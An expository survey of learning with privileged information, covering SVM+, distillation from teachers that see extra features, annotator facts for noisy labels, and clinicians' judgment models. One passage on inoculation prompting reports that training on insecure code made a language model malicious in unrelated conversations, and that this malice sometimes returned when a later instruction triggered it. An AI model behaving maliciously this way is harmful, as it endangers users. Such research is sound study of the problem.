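Another experiment is closer to the original purpose of SVM+. The learner uses 50 points in a plane to learn to predict whether a point lies inside a circle. Bokov and colleagues corrupted training labels near the circle and let z be a noisy measurement of each point's distance from it. Their classifier gives labels near the circle less influence, on the assumption that they are less reliable, which SVM+ does not do. As they added noise to z, ΔZ and the gain in accuracy shrank together towards zero.

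Both tests are small, and in both, removing z leaves the learned parameters unchanged, so they don't test how much of the potential would remain after a harder conversion. The correlation comes from varying only the overlap, a property of the task that affects both quantities, so it does not show that ΔZ could rank a biopsy against a blood test for the same patients. The formal guarantees require a bounded loss, which neither experiment uses, so Bokov and colleagues treat the gap in these experiments as a diagnostic. Computing the gap requires x, z and y for every training example, so someone who has only a teacher's labels can't compute it.

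## Distilling a teacher trained on privileged features

Generalized distillation turns the teacher's evidence into a second label for each training example, which any learning algorithm can use, whereas SVM+ uses that evidence only to estimate slack. Lopez-Paz and colleagues train a teacher on z and y. They then compute a soft label for each training example by dividing the teacher's class scores by a temperature T and converting the results to probabilities. Finally, they train the student on x, with weight 1 − λ on the true labels and λ on the soft ones.

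The temperature controls how confident the soft labels are. If the teacher's scores for two classes differ by 4, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 4. With many classes, a higher temperature makes it easier to see which rejected classes came close. It also pulls every soft label towards equal probabilities, and the student inherits this underconfidence as error.

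### Why soft labels can speed up learning

Suppose the teacher is correct, in the sense that its soft label is p, the true probability that y = 1 given x and z. Among cases with the same x,

Var(y | x) = average of Var(y | x, z) + Var(p | x).

The first term is the randomness that remains after the teacher has seen z. A student has to average out both terms when it trains on true labels, but only the second when it trains on soft labels.

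For example, suppose that at one x the teacher's probability is 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance. The true labels and the soft labels both average 0.7. The true labels have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.17 is the variance that remains on average once the teacher's probability is known (0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second). The soft labels have only the other 0.04. Since 0.21 / 0.04 = 5.25, 100 soft labels estimate the average as precisely as 525 true labels.

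If z determines y exactly, this advantage disappears. A doctor with perfect biopsies would give each patient a probability of 0 or 1, so her soft labels would be the true labels, with the same variance.

In the four-part split, correct soft labels contain no leftover chance but still contain the lost signal, which the student has to average out like noise. With unlimited data, a flexible student reaches the same answer from either kind of label. This may not hold for a student with a limited architecture. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) argues that summary statistics of a dataset can lower the error that a fixed architecture approaches as data grows, although they add no new information.

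The calculation leaves out how the teacher learned p. A teacher that knew the true rate without seeing z would write 0.7 every time, with no variance, but it would already have solved the student's problem. Privileged information is useful if it makes the teacher's problem easier to learn from limited data than the student's. Lopez-Paz and colleagues build this into their theory by assuming the teacher learns at the fast rate 1/n. They also assume the student learns from soft labels faster than 1/√n. They believe this is generally true because a soft label contains more information than a class name, but they do not prove it.

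Trusting the teacher less where it disagrees with the true label can undo the benefit. *A Generalized Meta-loss function for regression and classification using privileged information* (Asif, Dawood and Minhas, 2018) replaces λ with a separate weight for each example, which falls as the teacher's loss on that example rises. This protects the student from a bad teacher. But when a correct teacher predicts 0.9, one label in ten will be 0, and the method treats those cases as the teacher's mistakes. In the example above, with squared loss and the paper's weighting constant set to 1, the student's answer would drop from 0.7 to about 0.675, no matter how much data it had.

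### Two synthetic successes and two failures

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tried their method on artificial data with 50 input features, using logistic regression for both teacher and student. They trained on 200 examples, tested on 10,000 and repeated each experiment 100 times. They set λ = T = 1, so the student learned from soft labels alone.

| Privileged information z | Accuracy using z | Accuracy using x | Distilled student |
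|---|---|---|---|
| The noise-free score behind each noisy label | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| A clean copy of noisy inputs | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

This setup is ideal for distillation. The noise-free score is a weighted sum of the features in x, so no signal is lost, and correct soft labels have no variance at a given x. The teacher also learns one weight instead of 50.

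When z is a clean copy of the inputs, it determines y, and most of the teacher's advantage comes from signal that the student cannot recover from x. The noise in x is as large as the signal, and a short calculation shows that no rule using only x could be right more than 75% of the time. At most 7 points of the teacher's 22-point advantage (90% against 68%) were therefore available to any student. The distilled student gained two points, which was not statistically significant.

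The three fixed features also determine y, yet distillation helped a great deal here. The teacher was a logistic regression, so its probabilities were graded, closer to one half for examples near its boundary, whereas the correct probabilities would all be 0 or 1. The student can work out an example's distance to the teacher's boundary from its soft label, and 200 distances are more than enough to find 50 weights. The grading is technically an error that the student inherits, but it does no harm when only the predicted class counts.

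When the relevant features change from example to example, nothing in x indicates which ones they are, so the student stays near chance even though the teacher is almost always right.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues also report three experiments on real data:

- On MNIST, the teacher saw the original digits of 28 by 28 pixels and the student saw them reduced to 7 by 7. With 300 or 500 training images, distillation clearly improved the student, and the benefit shrank as they added data.
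- On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the student saw pictures with added noise. The teacher learned from 300 labelled clean pictures and then labelled all 50,000. This helped the student, but distilling on the 300 labelled pictures alone did not.
- On SARCOS, a dataset from a robot arm, the teacher predicted the torque at each joint from the other six torques, and the student predicted it from 21 other measurements. At the right temperature, the student matched its teacher.

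### When the teacher has to learn too

The CIFAR-10 result suggests that unlabelled examples matter, and Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, work out why for linear regression. They study privileged features distillation, a version of the method in which the teacher sees both x and z. In their model, x and z are independent and y is a weighted sum of both plus noise. Let V be the part of the label's variance that z explains, and U the part that neither x nor z explains. There are n examples with labels and m more with x and z but no label. If x has d features and z has k, the expected squared error in the student's weights is about

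dU/(n − d − k − 1) + dV/(n + m − d − 1),

compared with d(U + V)/(n − d − 1) for ordinary regression on x.

In the earlier calculation, a perfect teacher removed U's contribution to the error and left V's. In this model, the teacher has to learn from the noisy labels, so U's contribution remains. V's contribution shrinks because the teacher can label the m extra examples and the student can average over them. With d = k = 10, U = 1, V = 4 and 100 labelled examples, ordinary regression has an error of 0.56. Distillation with 900 additional unlabelled examples reduces it to 0.17.

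Without unlabelled examples, distillation gives no gain in this model. The teacher's fitted values differ from the labels only by residuals that are uncorrelated with every feature in x, so regressing the labels or the fitted values on x gives the same weights. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* that distillation slightly increases the error in this case, but they omit a small term that cancels the increase.

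### Clicks, carts and purchases

Shopping sites naturally collect privileged features. Whether a customer clicked on a product is a strong clue to whether she bought it, but the site has to rank the products before she clicks.

Yang and colleagues tested distillation on three public collections of search queries and documents. They turned human relevance ratings into yes-or-no labels with some randomness, and used the features most correlated with the label as z. Their measure, NDCG@8, scores the top eight results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant results near the top.

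| Student | Yahoo | Istella | Web30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.517 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher saw x only | 0.522 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher saw z only | 0.557 | 0.380 | 0.205 |
| Teacher saw x and z | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.252 |
| (Score of the teacher that saw x and z) | 0.613 | 0.424 | 0.249 |

A teacher that saw only z, as in the original recipe, made the student worse on two of the three collections, because z alone was a poor basis for ranking there and the student copied the poor rankings. With a teacher that saw both x and z, the student improved on all three. On Yahoo it gained about half of what its teacher had gained from z.

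Yang and colleagues then ranked products from Amazon's search logs by how likely customers were to buy them. The student saw only the query and the product title. All scores are relative to a model without a teacher.

| Privileged feature | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the results page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Added to cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

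Showing the teacher what a customer put in her cart more than doubled the teacher's score, but helped the student slightly less than showing the teacher the product's position did. In the terms of Bokov and colleagues, the cart has the most potential, but little of it is realized. The students' scores differ by less than 0.01, so their order may be due to chance. It is much clearer that the teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to the student's. Distilling from an average of three teachers, one for each feature, gave the best student score, 1.112. A student pretrained to predict clicks and then trained on purchases scored 1.077, so distillation is not the only way to use this information.

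A controlled experiment supports the idea that a feature can be too predictive. Yang and colleagues gave the student all the original features and created an artificial privileged feature z whose correlation with y they could adjust, up to z = y. As the correlation rose, the student improved at first and then got worse. They attribute the decline to the high variance of the teacher's predictions. This fits the variance argument, since a teacher that receives y as a feature can only reproduce it.

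Their theorem does not explain this decline. In the formula above, adding features to z moves variance from U to V, which reduces the student's error, but it also raises k, which increases the error, so adding many weak features can do harm. If k stays fixed, though, a more predictive feature always reduces the error, and both the artificial z and the cart are single features. The unlabelled data may partly explain the decline. In the public collections, it consisted of queries for which every label was 0, so a teacher with z = y would mark every document as 0. Yang and colleagues found separately that using these queries as ordinary labelled data made the distilled students worse.

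### Does the privileged information deserve the credit?

Provodin and colleagues doubt that the reported gains come from privileged information at all. They reran the experiments of Lopez-Paz and colleagues and found a different explanation for almost every success.

In the synthetic experiment with noise-free scores, the gain reappeared at 200 training examples, where the distilled student reached 95% and the ordinary one 87%. The ordinary student caught up at 2,000 examples, and at 5,000 with the three fixed features. On MNIST, the original experiment had stopped after 50 passes through the data, and the advantage disappeared when all the models trained for longer.

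The SARCOS result came from a mistake in the original code, which divided the teacher's numerical predictions by the temperature, so a higher temperature pushed the student's targets towards zero. Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that always predicted zero and got the best-performing student.

They then tried four larger datasets, with teachers that saw both x and z. The first two rows show a ranking score where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the last two show accuracy in percent.

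| Task | No teacher | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, with clicks and cart additions as z | 63.13 | 62.88 | 73.23 |
| Heart disease, with age, income and similar facts as z | 61.64 | 61.11 | 67.38 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.28 | 90.29 | 91.35 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.05 | 69.09 | 73.08 |

The privileged features helped every teacher but did not help any of the students. Provodin and colleagues conclude that there is no solid theoretical or empirical evidence that learning with privileged information works in realistic settings.

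Their reruns settle the SARCOS and MNIST cases, but the synthetic result is less damaging than it looks. Soft labels reduce the number of examples a student needs, so their benefit should shrink as the amount of data grows. A student that does as well with 200 examples as another does with 2,000 has still benefited, although few real teachers could supply a noise-free score. A gain would also be hard to find on the four larger datasets. The three whose sizes they give have roughly 90,000 to 900,000 examples, and the students had no additional unlabelled data. Under those conditions, the theory of Yang and colleagues also predicts little or no improvement.

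Provodin and colleagues attribute the theoretical gain in Yang and colleagues' paper largely to unlabelled data. In the ranking experiments, the teacher that saw only x labelled the same extra queries as the teacher that saw x and z, but its students improved by 1% on Yahoo and not at all on the other two collections. Students of the teacher that also saw z improved by 9.5%, 3.7% and 4.5%. Short training does not explain the gains either, because Yang and colleagues compared each model at its best point in 100 passes. They picked that point by test score, which inflates the results of every method, including the one without a teacher. Privileged information and unlabelled data most likely work together, since z makes the teacher's extra labels useful.

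### Results from 2026

*Learning from the Future* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the experiment needed to settle the dispute, because it varies z and keeps the rest of the method the same. The system recommends the next item to a customer based on her past choices. During training, the same network also acts as the teacher, which sees the items she chose afterwards. The teacher learns from the true next item, and the student learns only to match the teacher's probabilities.

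Tang and colleagues varied how much of the future the teacher could see, from none to all of it. The student's performance rose and dipped at the same points as the teacher's, and the student gained about half as much. This is good evidence that the future choices matter, but weaker evidence that the benefit reaches the student through soft labels. Teacher and student share all their weights, so training the teacher on z also changes the student directly.

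The gap between teacher and student widened as the teacher saw more, which would be expected if much of the extra evidence was lost signal. Tang and colleagues try to keep such evidence out of the training targets by skipping the examples on which teacher and student disagree most. Skipping a fifth of the examples improved the student by about 7% over using them all on a dataset of video game reviews, but made little difference on Yelp reviews.

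This filter could be dangerous where probabilities matter. The part of the teacher's signal that the student can't predict averages out only if the student trains on all of it. For the hundred look-alike films with thirty cancers, a student correctly answers 0.3, and a teacher with perfect biopsies disagrees with it most on the thirty patients who are ill. If the filter keeps the 60% of cases with the least disagreement, plus ties, it drops every cancer, and the student learns to answer 0. A recommender needs only a good ranking, so it may tolerate such distortions better than a medical program.

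In advertising, privileged features are often missing for many training examples. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HME-PFD*, predict whether someone who clicks on an advertisement at Meta will buy or install something. Their privileged features include how long the person stayed on the advertiser's page. They give the student several output heads for copying the teacher, and use the privileged features to assign each training example to a head. They discard these heads after training.

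This lowered the prediction error by 0.06% to 0.09% on one task and by 0.25% to 0.42% on another, compared with a student that has no teacher. Most of the three-head designs that Xu and colleagues tried beat ordinary one-head distillation, but by 0.04% at most. They consider even the smallest gains over no teacher worthwhile for a large advertising business. Their datasets contain billions of interactions, which leaves little variance for soft labels to remove.

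## Using facts about the annotator to explain wrong labels

Companies that pay crowd workers to label training data can record who gave each label, how long they took and how much practice they had. A worker's identity can help a lot in judging whether to trust a label, even though it reveals almost nothing about what is in the picture. When these records serve as z, the training data are triplets (x, z, g). The learning algorithm receives z, as in Vapnik's setting, but no true labels, as in the reversed setting.

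### A worker who labels at random

In *Transfer and Marginalize*, Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) start with the example of a malicious or lazy worker who labels pictures at random. A learner that has only x and g will try to fit these labels and may memorize them. If it is also told who gave each label, it can learn that this worker's labels are unrelated to the pictures. Collier and colleagues call this explaining away the noise.

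In their first test, the true labels follow the curve y = sin(2πx). With probability 0.3, a lazy worker replaces the label with a random number between −1 and 1, and z records when this happens. The random numbers average to zero, so the average label at x is 0.7 sin(2πx), a flattened version of the curve. The error (the random number minus the true value) depends on x even though the worker ignores x. The missing 0.3 sin(2πx) is inherited error, which collecting more labels would not correct.

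### How TRAM works

TRAM, short for "transfer and marginalize", is a neural network with two outputs:

1. A shared part of the network turns x into a list of features.
2. One output head receives these features together with z and predicts g.
3. Another head receives only the features and also predicts g.
4. Both heads learn from their own errors, but only the head with z can change the shared features. Training blocks the other head's gradients (the corrections computed from its errors) before they reach the shared part.
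5. In use, the program drops the head with z and answers with the other one.

The head with z can fit the lazy worker's labels using the worker's identity, so those labels have little effect on the shared features. The head without z still trains on these labels, but it can only combine features learned through the other head.

Bokov and colleagues describe another way to remove z, which is to average the predictions of a network that sees z over the likely values of z. This requires knowing how z depends on x. In practice, researchers draw values of z at random from the training set, which ignores any dependence on x and can take thousands of evaluations per prediction. TRAM's second head avoids these evaluations by learning the average directly.

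But it still learns the average label, which includes the lazy worker's answers. Provodin and colleagues repeated the curve experiment with longer training, and both TRAM and an ordinary network converged to the flattened curve. TRAM converged sooner, but it did equally well when they replaced z with zeros, so the speed came from the architecture. The theory in the TRAM paper has a similar limit. It shows when z lowers a linear model's error in predicting new labels, and those labels still include z's contribution.

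On real data, TRAM can still help a network that would otherwise memorize wrong labels. Collier and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10H, in which crowd workers relabelled 10,000 small pictures. They kept only the labels from the 41 workers who were right less than 85% of the time and from 41 others, so about 79% of the labels were correct. TRAM raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1%. It also raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.5% on a version of ImageNet, a much larger picture collection, whose labels came from 16 neural networks and one random labeller.

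Ordinary distillation without z did as well, with 70.1% and 72.6%. Combining distillation with TRAM gave 71.8% and 73.8%, so the two methods seem to help in partly different ways. With a network a quarter of the size, TRAM's gain on ImageNet fell from 0.8 points to 0.3. This fits the idea that z mainly prevents memorization, since a small network can memorize less.

### Which facts help

In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on the same datasets and varied z. Two of the datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, give facts about the workers only as averages over batches of pictures, while CIFAR-10H gives them for each label. In the noisiest versions of CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N, the experimenters chose a wrong label whenever at least one worker had given one.

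They also released ImageNet-PI, in which 16 trained networks label all of ImageNet. Each label is drawn at random from a network's predicted probabilities, which are first adjusted to be less confident. The privileged information is the network's size, its accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and its confidence in the label. Measuring that accuracy requires true labels, which a company with only crowd labels would not have.

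The table shows test accuracy in percent against the true labels. All columns after "No z" are for TRAM.

| Dataset (share of training labels that are correct) | No z | Recorded facts | Whether the label is wrong | The label itself | Wrong labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (35.4%) | 55.0 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10N (59.8%) | 80.6 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 48.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100N (59.8%) | 60.4 | 59.7 | 62.4 | 34.9 | 67.4 |
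| ImageNet-PI (16.2%) | 47.7 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 41.0 | 56.5 |

The recorded facts helped when they described individual labels but had no effect when they were batch averages. They also helped less when fewer labels were wrong. On a version of CIFAR-10H with 95.1% correct labels, TRAM scored 85.1%, compared with 85.8% without z.

When z was the training label itself, TRAM did far worse than a network without privileged information. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the head that receives z can copy the label from it. That head soon makes almost no errors, and only its errors can improve the shared features. In ordinary cross-entropy training, the correction is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. Once the head gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the correction is about one ninetieth of what it was at 0.1. The features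 stop improving before they have captured much about the pictures, and they are the only input to the head that will be used after training.

The same shortcut is useful if it exists only for wrong labels. In the last column, z reveals the label when the label is wrong and is otherwise blank. The head with z then memorizes the wrong labels without using the picture, and the shared features learn mostly from the correct ones. A z that shows only whether the label is wrong helps less, because the network still needs the picture to predict which wrong label was given.

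Nobody could supply that kind of z without already knowing the true labels, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a partial substitute. Memorizing a wrong label only requires a way to recognize the example, so they added to z a unique random code for each example, which contains no information about the annotator. This raised TRAM's accuracy on CIFAR-10N from 80.5% to 83.9%.

Distillation has less of this weakness because the student trains separately from the teacher. On the three CIFAR datasets, giving the teacher the labels as z changed the student's accuracy by less than a point. But distillation also gained little from the recorded facts.

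### Keeping wrong labels away from the predictor

Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Pi-DUAL*, object that methods like TRAM still learn to predict the noisy labels. Their own network aims at the true ones. During training, its output scores are

(1 − γ(z)) f(x) + γ(z) e(z).

Here f is the prediction network, e is a noise network that takes only z as input, and the gate γ(z) is a number between 0 and 1. Training compares only the combined output with g, so f does not have to fit a label that the gate assigns to e. After training, the program outputs f(x) alone.

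The ideal gate is 1 on the lazy worker's labels and 0 on everyone else's. Then f learns only from the careful workers, and in the curve experiment it would recover the full curve. This works even if the lazy worker labelled most pictures of a certain kind, as long as careful workers labelled some of them.

The table gives accuracy in percent, including a version in which z is only a random code for each example.

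| Dataset | No z | Best earlier method with z | Pi-DUAL | Pi-DUAL, random code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 51.1 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4 | 61.1 | 64.2 | 61.8 |
| ImageNet-PI, less noise | 68.2 | 70.3 | 71.6 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet-PI, more noise | 47.2 | 55.3 | 62.1 | 47.0 |

The last column is good evidence that facts about the labeller can matter. On CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-PI, almost all of the gain disappears without them. On CIFAR-10N, where the facts are batch averages, most of the gain remains, and a method that uses no z reached 86.6%, better than Pi-DUAL.

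This result is compatible with the negative findings of Provodin and colleagues. They tested TRAM on four larger datasets, where it matched ordinary training on three and did worse on the fourth (66.5% against 69.1%). Their z contained no facts about a labeller, so the experiments did not test whether such facts can explain wrong labels.

Pi-DUAL's gate works much like a weight on each training example, because it multiplies every correction to f by 1 − γ(z). On ImageNet-PI, the noise network fitted almost none of the labels, and the gate alone reached the same accuracy without it, about 62%. Like a weighted support vector machine, and unlike SVM+, the gate can make the learner ignore a bad label completely.

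Wang and colleagues assume that mistakes depend on z and not on x. Their method worked well on ImageNet-PI even though its networks often confuse similar breeds of dog, which violates this assumption. A mistake that every worker makes is a more serious problem. If all of them label a certain wolf as a dog, no fact about the workers separates the wrong labels from the right ones, and f learns the mistake.

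An older approach estimates the errors each worker tends to make. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes its most common form, forward correction, which uses a model of the worker's errors to adjust the classifier's prediction before comparing it with the worker's label during training. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 0.9 probability of showing cancer. If the worker is perfect, the predicted probability that they answer "cancer" is also 0.9. If they answer by tossing a coin, it is 0.5 whatever the classifier predicts, so their labels have no effect on the classifier. The simplest error models use one table per worker, recording how often the worker mistakes each label for another, so they miss mistakes that depend on the particular image.

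### Showing the cause or withholding it

All these methods show the learner a possible cause of the labeling mistakes during training and remove it later. The alternative is to withhold the cause and let the mistakes average out. The two approaches differ most when the cause is correlated with x.

Suppose two doctors score how serious the findings are on films from two scanners, with the same number of films from each scanner. The true score is 6 for every film from scanner A and 4 for every film from scanner B. The severe doctor scores every film one point too high, and the lenient doctor one point too low. The severe doctor happens to score mostly films from scanner A.

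| | Severe doctor | Lenient doctor | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A (truth 6) | 7, on 90% of films | 5, on 10% of films | 6.8 |
| Scanner B (truth 4) | 5, on 10% of films | 3, on 90% of films | 3.2 |

A student that is never told who scored each film learns 6.8 and 3.2. It would have learned 6 and 4 if the hospital had assigned films to doctors at random. Withholding the doctor's identity therefore works if the doctors' errors cancel at each x and there are enough labels to average. It requires no records and no theory of how the doctors err.

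A learner that knows who scored each film can compare the two doctors on the same scanner. It finds that they differ by two points, and that the scanners also differ by two points once the doctor is held fixed. What it answers in use depends on how it removes the doctor:

- If it averages over the doctors who usually score such films, it gets 6.8 and 3.2 again.
- If it gives both doctors equal weight on every film, it gets 6 and 4.

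TRAM aims to estimate the first of these averages, so giving it the cause as an input does not remove the inherited error. The same is true of *Knockout* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a method for missing inputs that randomly replaces z with a placeholder during training so that one network learns to predict both with and without z. Because the replacement is independent of x, the prediction with the placeholder is the ordinary average label given x.

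Drawing z at random from the whole training set gives the two doctors equal weight here, because each scored half the films. Collier and colleagues consider it a defect that this method ignores the link between z and x, and it is one if the goal is to predict the labels. When the goal is to predict the truth, however, ignoring the link removes the error.

Showing the cause also requires the doctors' work to overlap. If the severe doctor had scored every film from scanner A and the lenient doctor every film from scanner B, the labels would all be 7 or 3. The same labels would result if the doctors were unbiased and the true scores were 7 and 3, or if every true score were 5 and each doctor were off by two points.

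Search engines face this problem on a large scale. People click more on results near the top, whatever their quality, and a good engine puts the best results there, so position is correlated with relevance. Many companies use a two-tower model, which sets the log-odds of a click to

θₖ + r(x),

where θₖ is the effect of position k and r(x) is the relevance of the result. In use, the engine drops θₖ and ranks by r(x). Earlier studies had found that these models got worse as the engine that produced the clicks got better.

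Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that a two-tower model can separate position from relevance if the same result for the same query sometimes appears at different positions, in a way that links all the positions. Similar results at different positions are also enough, provided r changes smoothly with x. For the doctors, this means that any two of them are linked, either because they scored some of the same or similar films or through a chain of colleagues who did.

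Even then, the scanners' scores and the doctors' effects can be separated only up to a constant, because adding one point to both scores and subtracting one from both effects leaves every predicted label the same. The constant does not affect rankings, but a severity score needs a fixed point, such as a doctor known to be accurate or a few true scores. Giving the two doctors equal weight produced the right answer above only because their errors were equal and opposite.

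The learner must also model the error correctly. Suppose the lenient doctor is always correct, while the severe doctor adds two points on scanner A and none on scanner B. A least-squares fit that allows only one constant effect per doctor estimates that they differ by one point. If the learner then answers as the lenient doctor would, it gives 6.9 on scanner A and 3.9 on scanner B, while a student that never knew who scored the films gives 7.8 and 4.0. Knowing who scored the films therefore only halves the error on scanner A. In simulations, *Unidentified and Confounded?* found that a correct click model recovered the effect of position once the overlap condition held, however the engine chose its rankings. With an incorrect model, the bias grew as the rankings became less random.

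Finally, the doctor's effect has to be an error. Suppose the hospital sends sicker patients to the severe doctor, for reasons that do not show on the film, and both doctors score correctly. The labels could be the same as those in the table, but 6.8 and 3.2 would now be the best answers from the film, and removing the doctor's effect would remove real signal. Nothing in x, z and g distinguishes the two situations. With subjective labels, even true scores may not distinguish them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that disagreement over labels such as whether a comment is toxic often reflects different meanings rather than a worker's mistake.

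### When the learner already knows what the cause does

The learner doesn't need overlap if it already knows the effect of the cause. A learner told in advance that the severe doctor adds a point and the lenient doctor subtracts one could correct their labels of 7 and 3 to 6 and 4. Language models can use such knowledge through instructions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. Without the instruction, the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

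Every training example had the instruction, the Spanish and the capitals, so the data alone could not show whether the instruction accounted for the Spanish or the capitals. The model had to have learned the instruction's meaning beforehand. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a smaller model to associate invented personas with Spanish or with capitals. An instruction that relied on one of these associations worked only after the model had learned it.

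The method therefore depends on how well the instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, find that instructions that elicit the behaviour more strongly before training leave less of it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many such instructions failed to elicit harmful advice, possibly because the original model refused. The behaviour can also return. Training on insecure code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, and an instruction during training greatly reduced this. But the malice sometimes came back when Tan and colleagues later told the model that it writes insecure code, an instruction they had not used in training.

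## Models trained on the decisions of clinicians and bail judges

Psychologists were training models on experts' judgments by the 1960s. When the model is meant to replace the expert, they call the practice judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to bootstrap resampling in statistics. Each training example is a pair (x, g), where x is the recorded facts of a case and g is the expert's conclusion. The psychologists used the true answers only after training, to compare the expert with the model.

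### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each profile had 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. He then compared the validity of the ratings and the model's predictions, meaning their correlation with the actual diagnoses.

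The typical clinician had a validity of .28 and the typical model .31. The difference was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more valid than the clinicians they imitated. When Goldberg fitted each model to about 86 profiles and tested it on the other 775, the model was still more valid than the clinician in 72% of the comparisons.

The clinicians had no privileged information, because they saw the same 11 scores as the model. The model mainly removed their inconsistency. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on two days, and a regression averages these differences out. The model also removed any use of the scores that a weighted sum cannot express, such as treating one score as alarming only when another is high. Clinicians at the time thought these combinations were important for telling psychosis from neurosis.

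Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also removes inconsistency, and it worked better. The averaged ratings had a validity of .35, while a linear model of them had a validity of .33. Averaging had left little inconsistency for the model to remove, so modelling lost slightly more validity than it gained.

Modeling the clinicians did not correct the errors in how they weighted the scores. Replacing the typical clinician with a model raised validity by .03, to .31. A regression fitted directly to the diagnoses reached .46, .15 higher than the model, and a simple formula that added three scores and subtracted two reached .44. Most of the weighting error must have been common to the clinicians, since pooling all 29 raised the model's validity only to .33.

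### The lens model equation

Goldberg explains the result with an equation from research on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which treats the truth and the judgment as two functions of the same cues. Fit one linear regression that predicts the truth y from x, and another that predicts the judgment g from x. Then

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²),

where

- rₐ is the judge's validity, the correlation between g and y;
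- Rₑ is the correlation between y and its regression on x, so it measures how predictable the truth is;
- Rₛ is the correlation between g and its regression on x, so it measures how predictable the judge is;
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, so it measures how well the judge weights the cues;
- C is the correlation between the two regressions' residuals, the parts of y and g that the cues do not predict linearly.

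The equation is an identity. Each variable is the sum of a prediction and a residual, and least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every cue. The covariance of g and y is therefore the covariance of the predictions plus the covariance of the residuals. Dividing by the product of the standard deviations of g and y gives the equation's two terms.

A model of the judge keeps the predictions and drops the residuals, so its validity is G Rₑ. Subtracting rₐ from this gives Goldberg's condition for the model to beat the judge:

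G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) > C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²).

The left side is the gain from applying the judge's weights with perfect consistency, and the right side is the loss from discarding whatever was valid in the judge's departures from them.

For the typical clinician on all 861 profiles, G was .68, Rₑ was .46, Rₛ was .77 and C was .08. The model's validity was .68 × .46 = .31. Its gain from consistency was .31 × .23 = .07 and its loss was .08 × .89 × .64 = .05, so it was ahead of the clinician by about .03 when the difference is calculated before rounding. The clinician would have matched the model with a C of about .13. For the averaged ratings, Rₛ rose to .89 and C to .13. The gain shrank to .04 and the loss was .05, so the model was less accurate than the averaged ratings.

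### What C measures

In this study, C can only reflect nonlinear use of the 11 scores. When the judge has privileged information, C also reflects the use of that information, because valid evidence outside x makes the judgment's residual correlate with the truth's residual. If the regressions are flexible enough to capture every pattern in x, the second term of the equation is the covariance of g and y given x, divided by their standard deviations. This quantity also appears in the general condition for a student to beat its teacher, although that condition concerns squared error, whereas correlation ignores a judge's habit of rating everyone too high.

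The careful and erratic doctors in the worked example at the start illustrate this. The careful doctor has a C of .89 and a validity of .98. The erratic doctor, who makes little use of the biopsy, has a C of .13 and a validity of .80. Each doctor's model has a validity of .89. Both doctors read the same biopsies, so a low C does not mean that a judge lacks good evidence.

Two meta-analyses show how often C is large enough to matter. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers 259 tasks from 78 papers, with about 320,000 individual judgments. On average, the judges had a validity of .55, their models had a validity of .64, and C was only .05. For many papers that gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero, which is reasonable for laboratory tasks where the experimenter generated the correct answers from the cues.

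The averages look different where judges probably had evidence of their own:

| Type of task | C | Judge's validity | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice judges | .03 | .56 | .11 |
| Expert judges | .17 | .49 | .01 |
| Experimenter supplied the cue values | .03 | .55 | .10 |
| Judges had to work out the cue values | .13 | .60 | .05 |

Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that judges who had to work out the cues for themselves relied on information missing from the researchers' models. They also suggest that expertise lets people use patterns that a linear model cannot capture. The table can't separate these explanations because C combines them.

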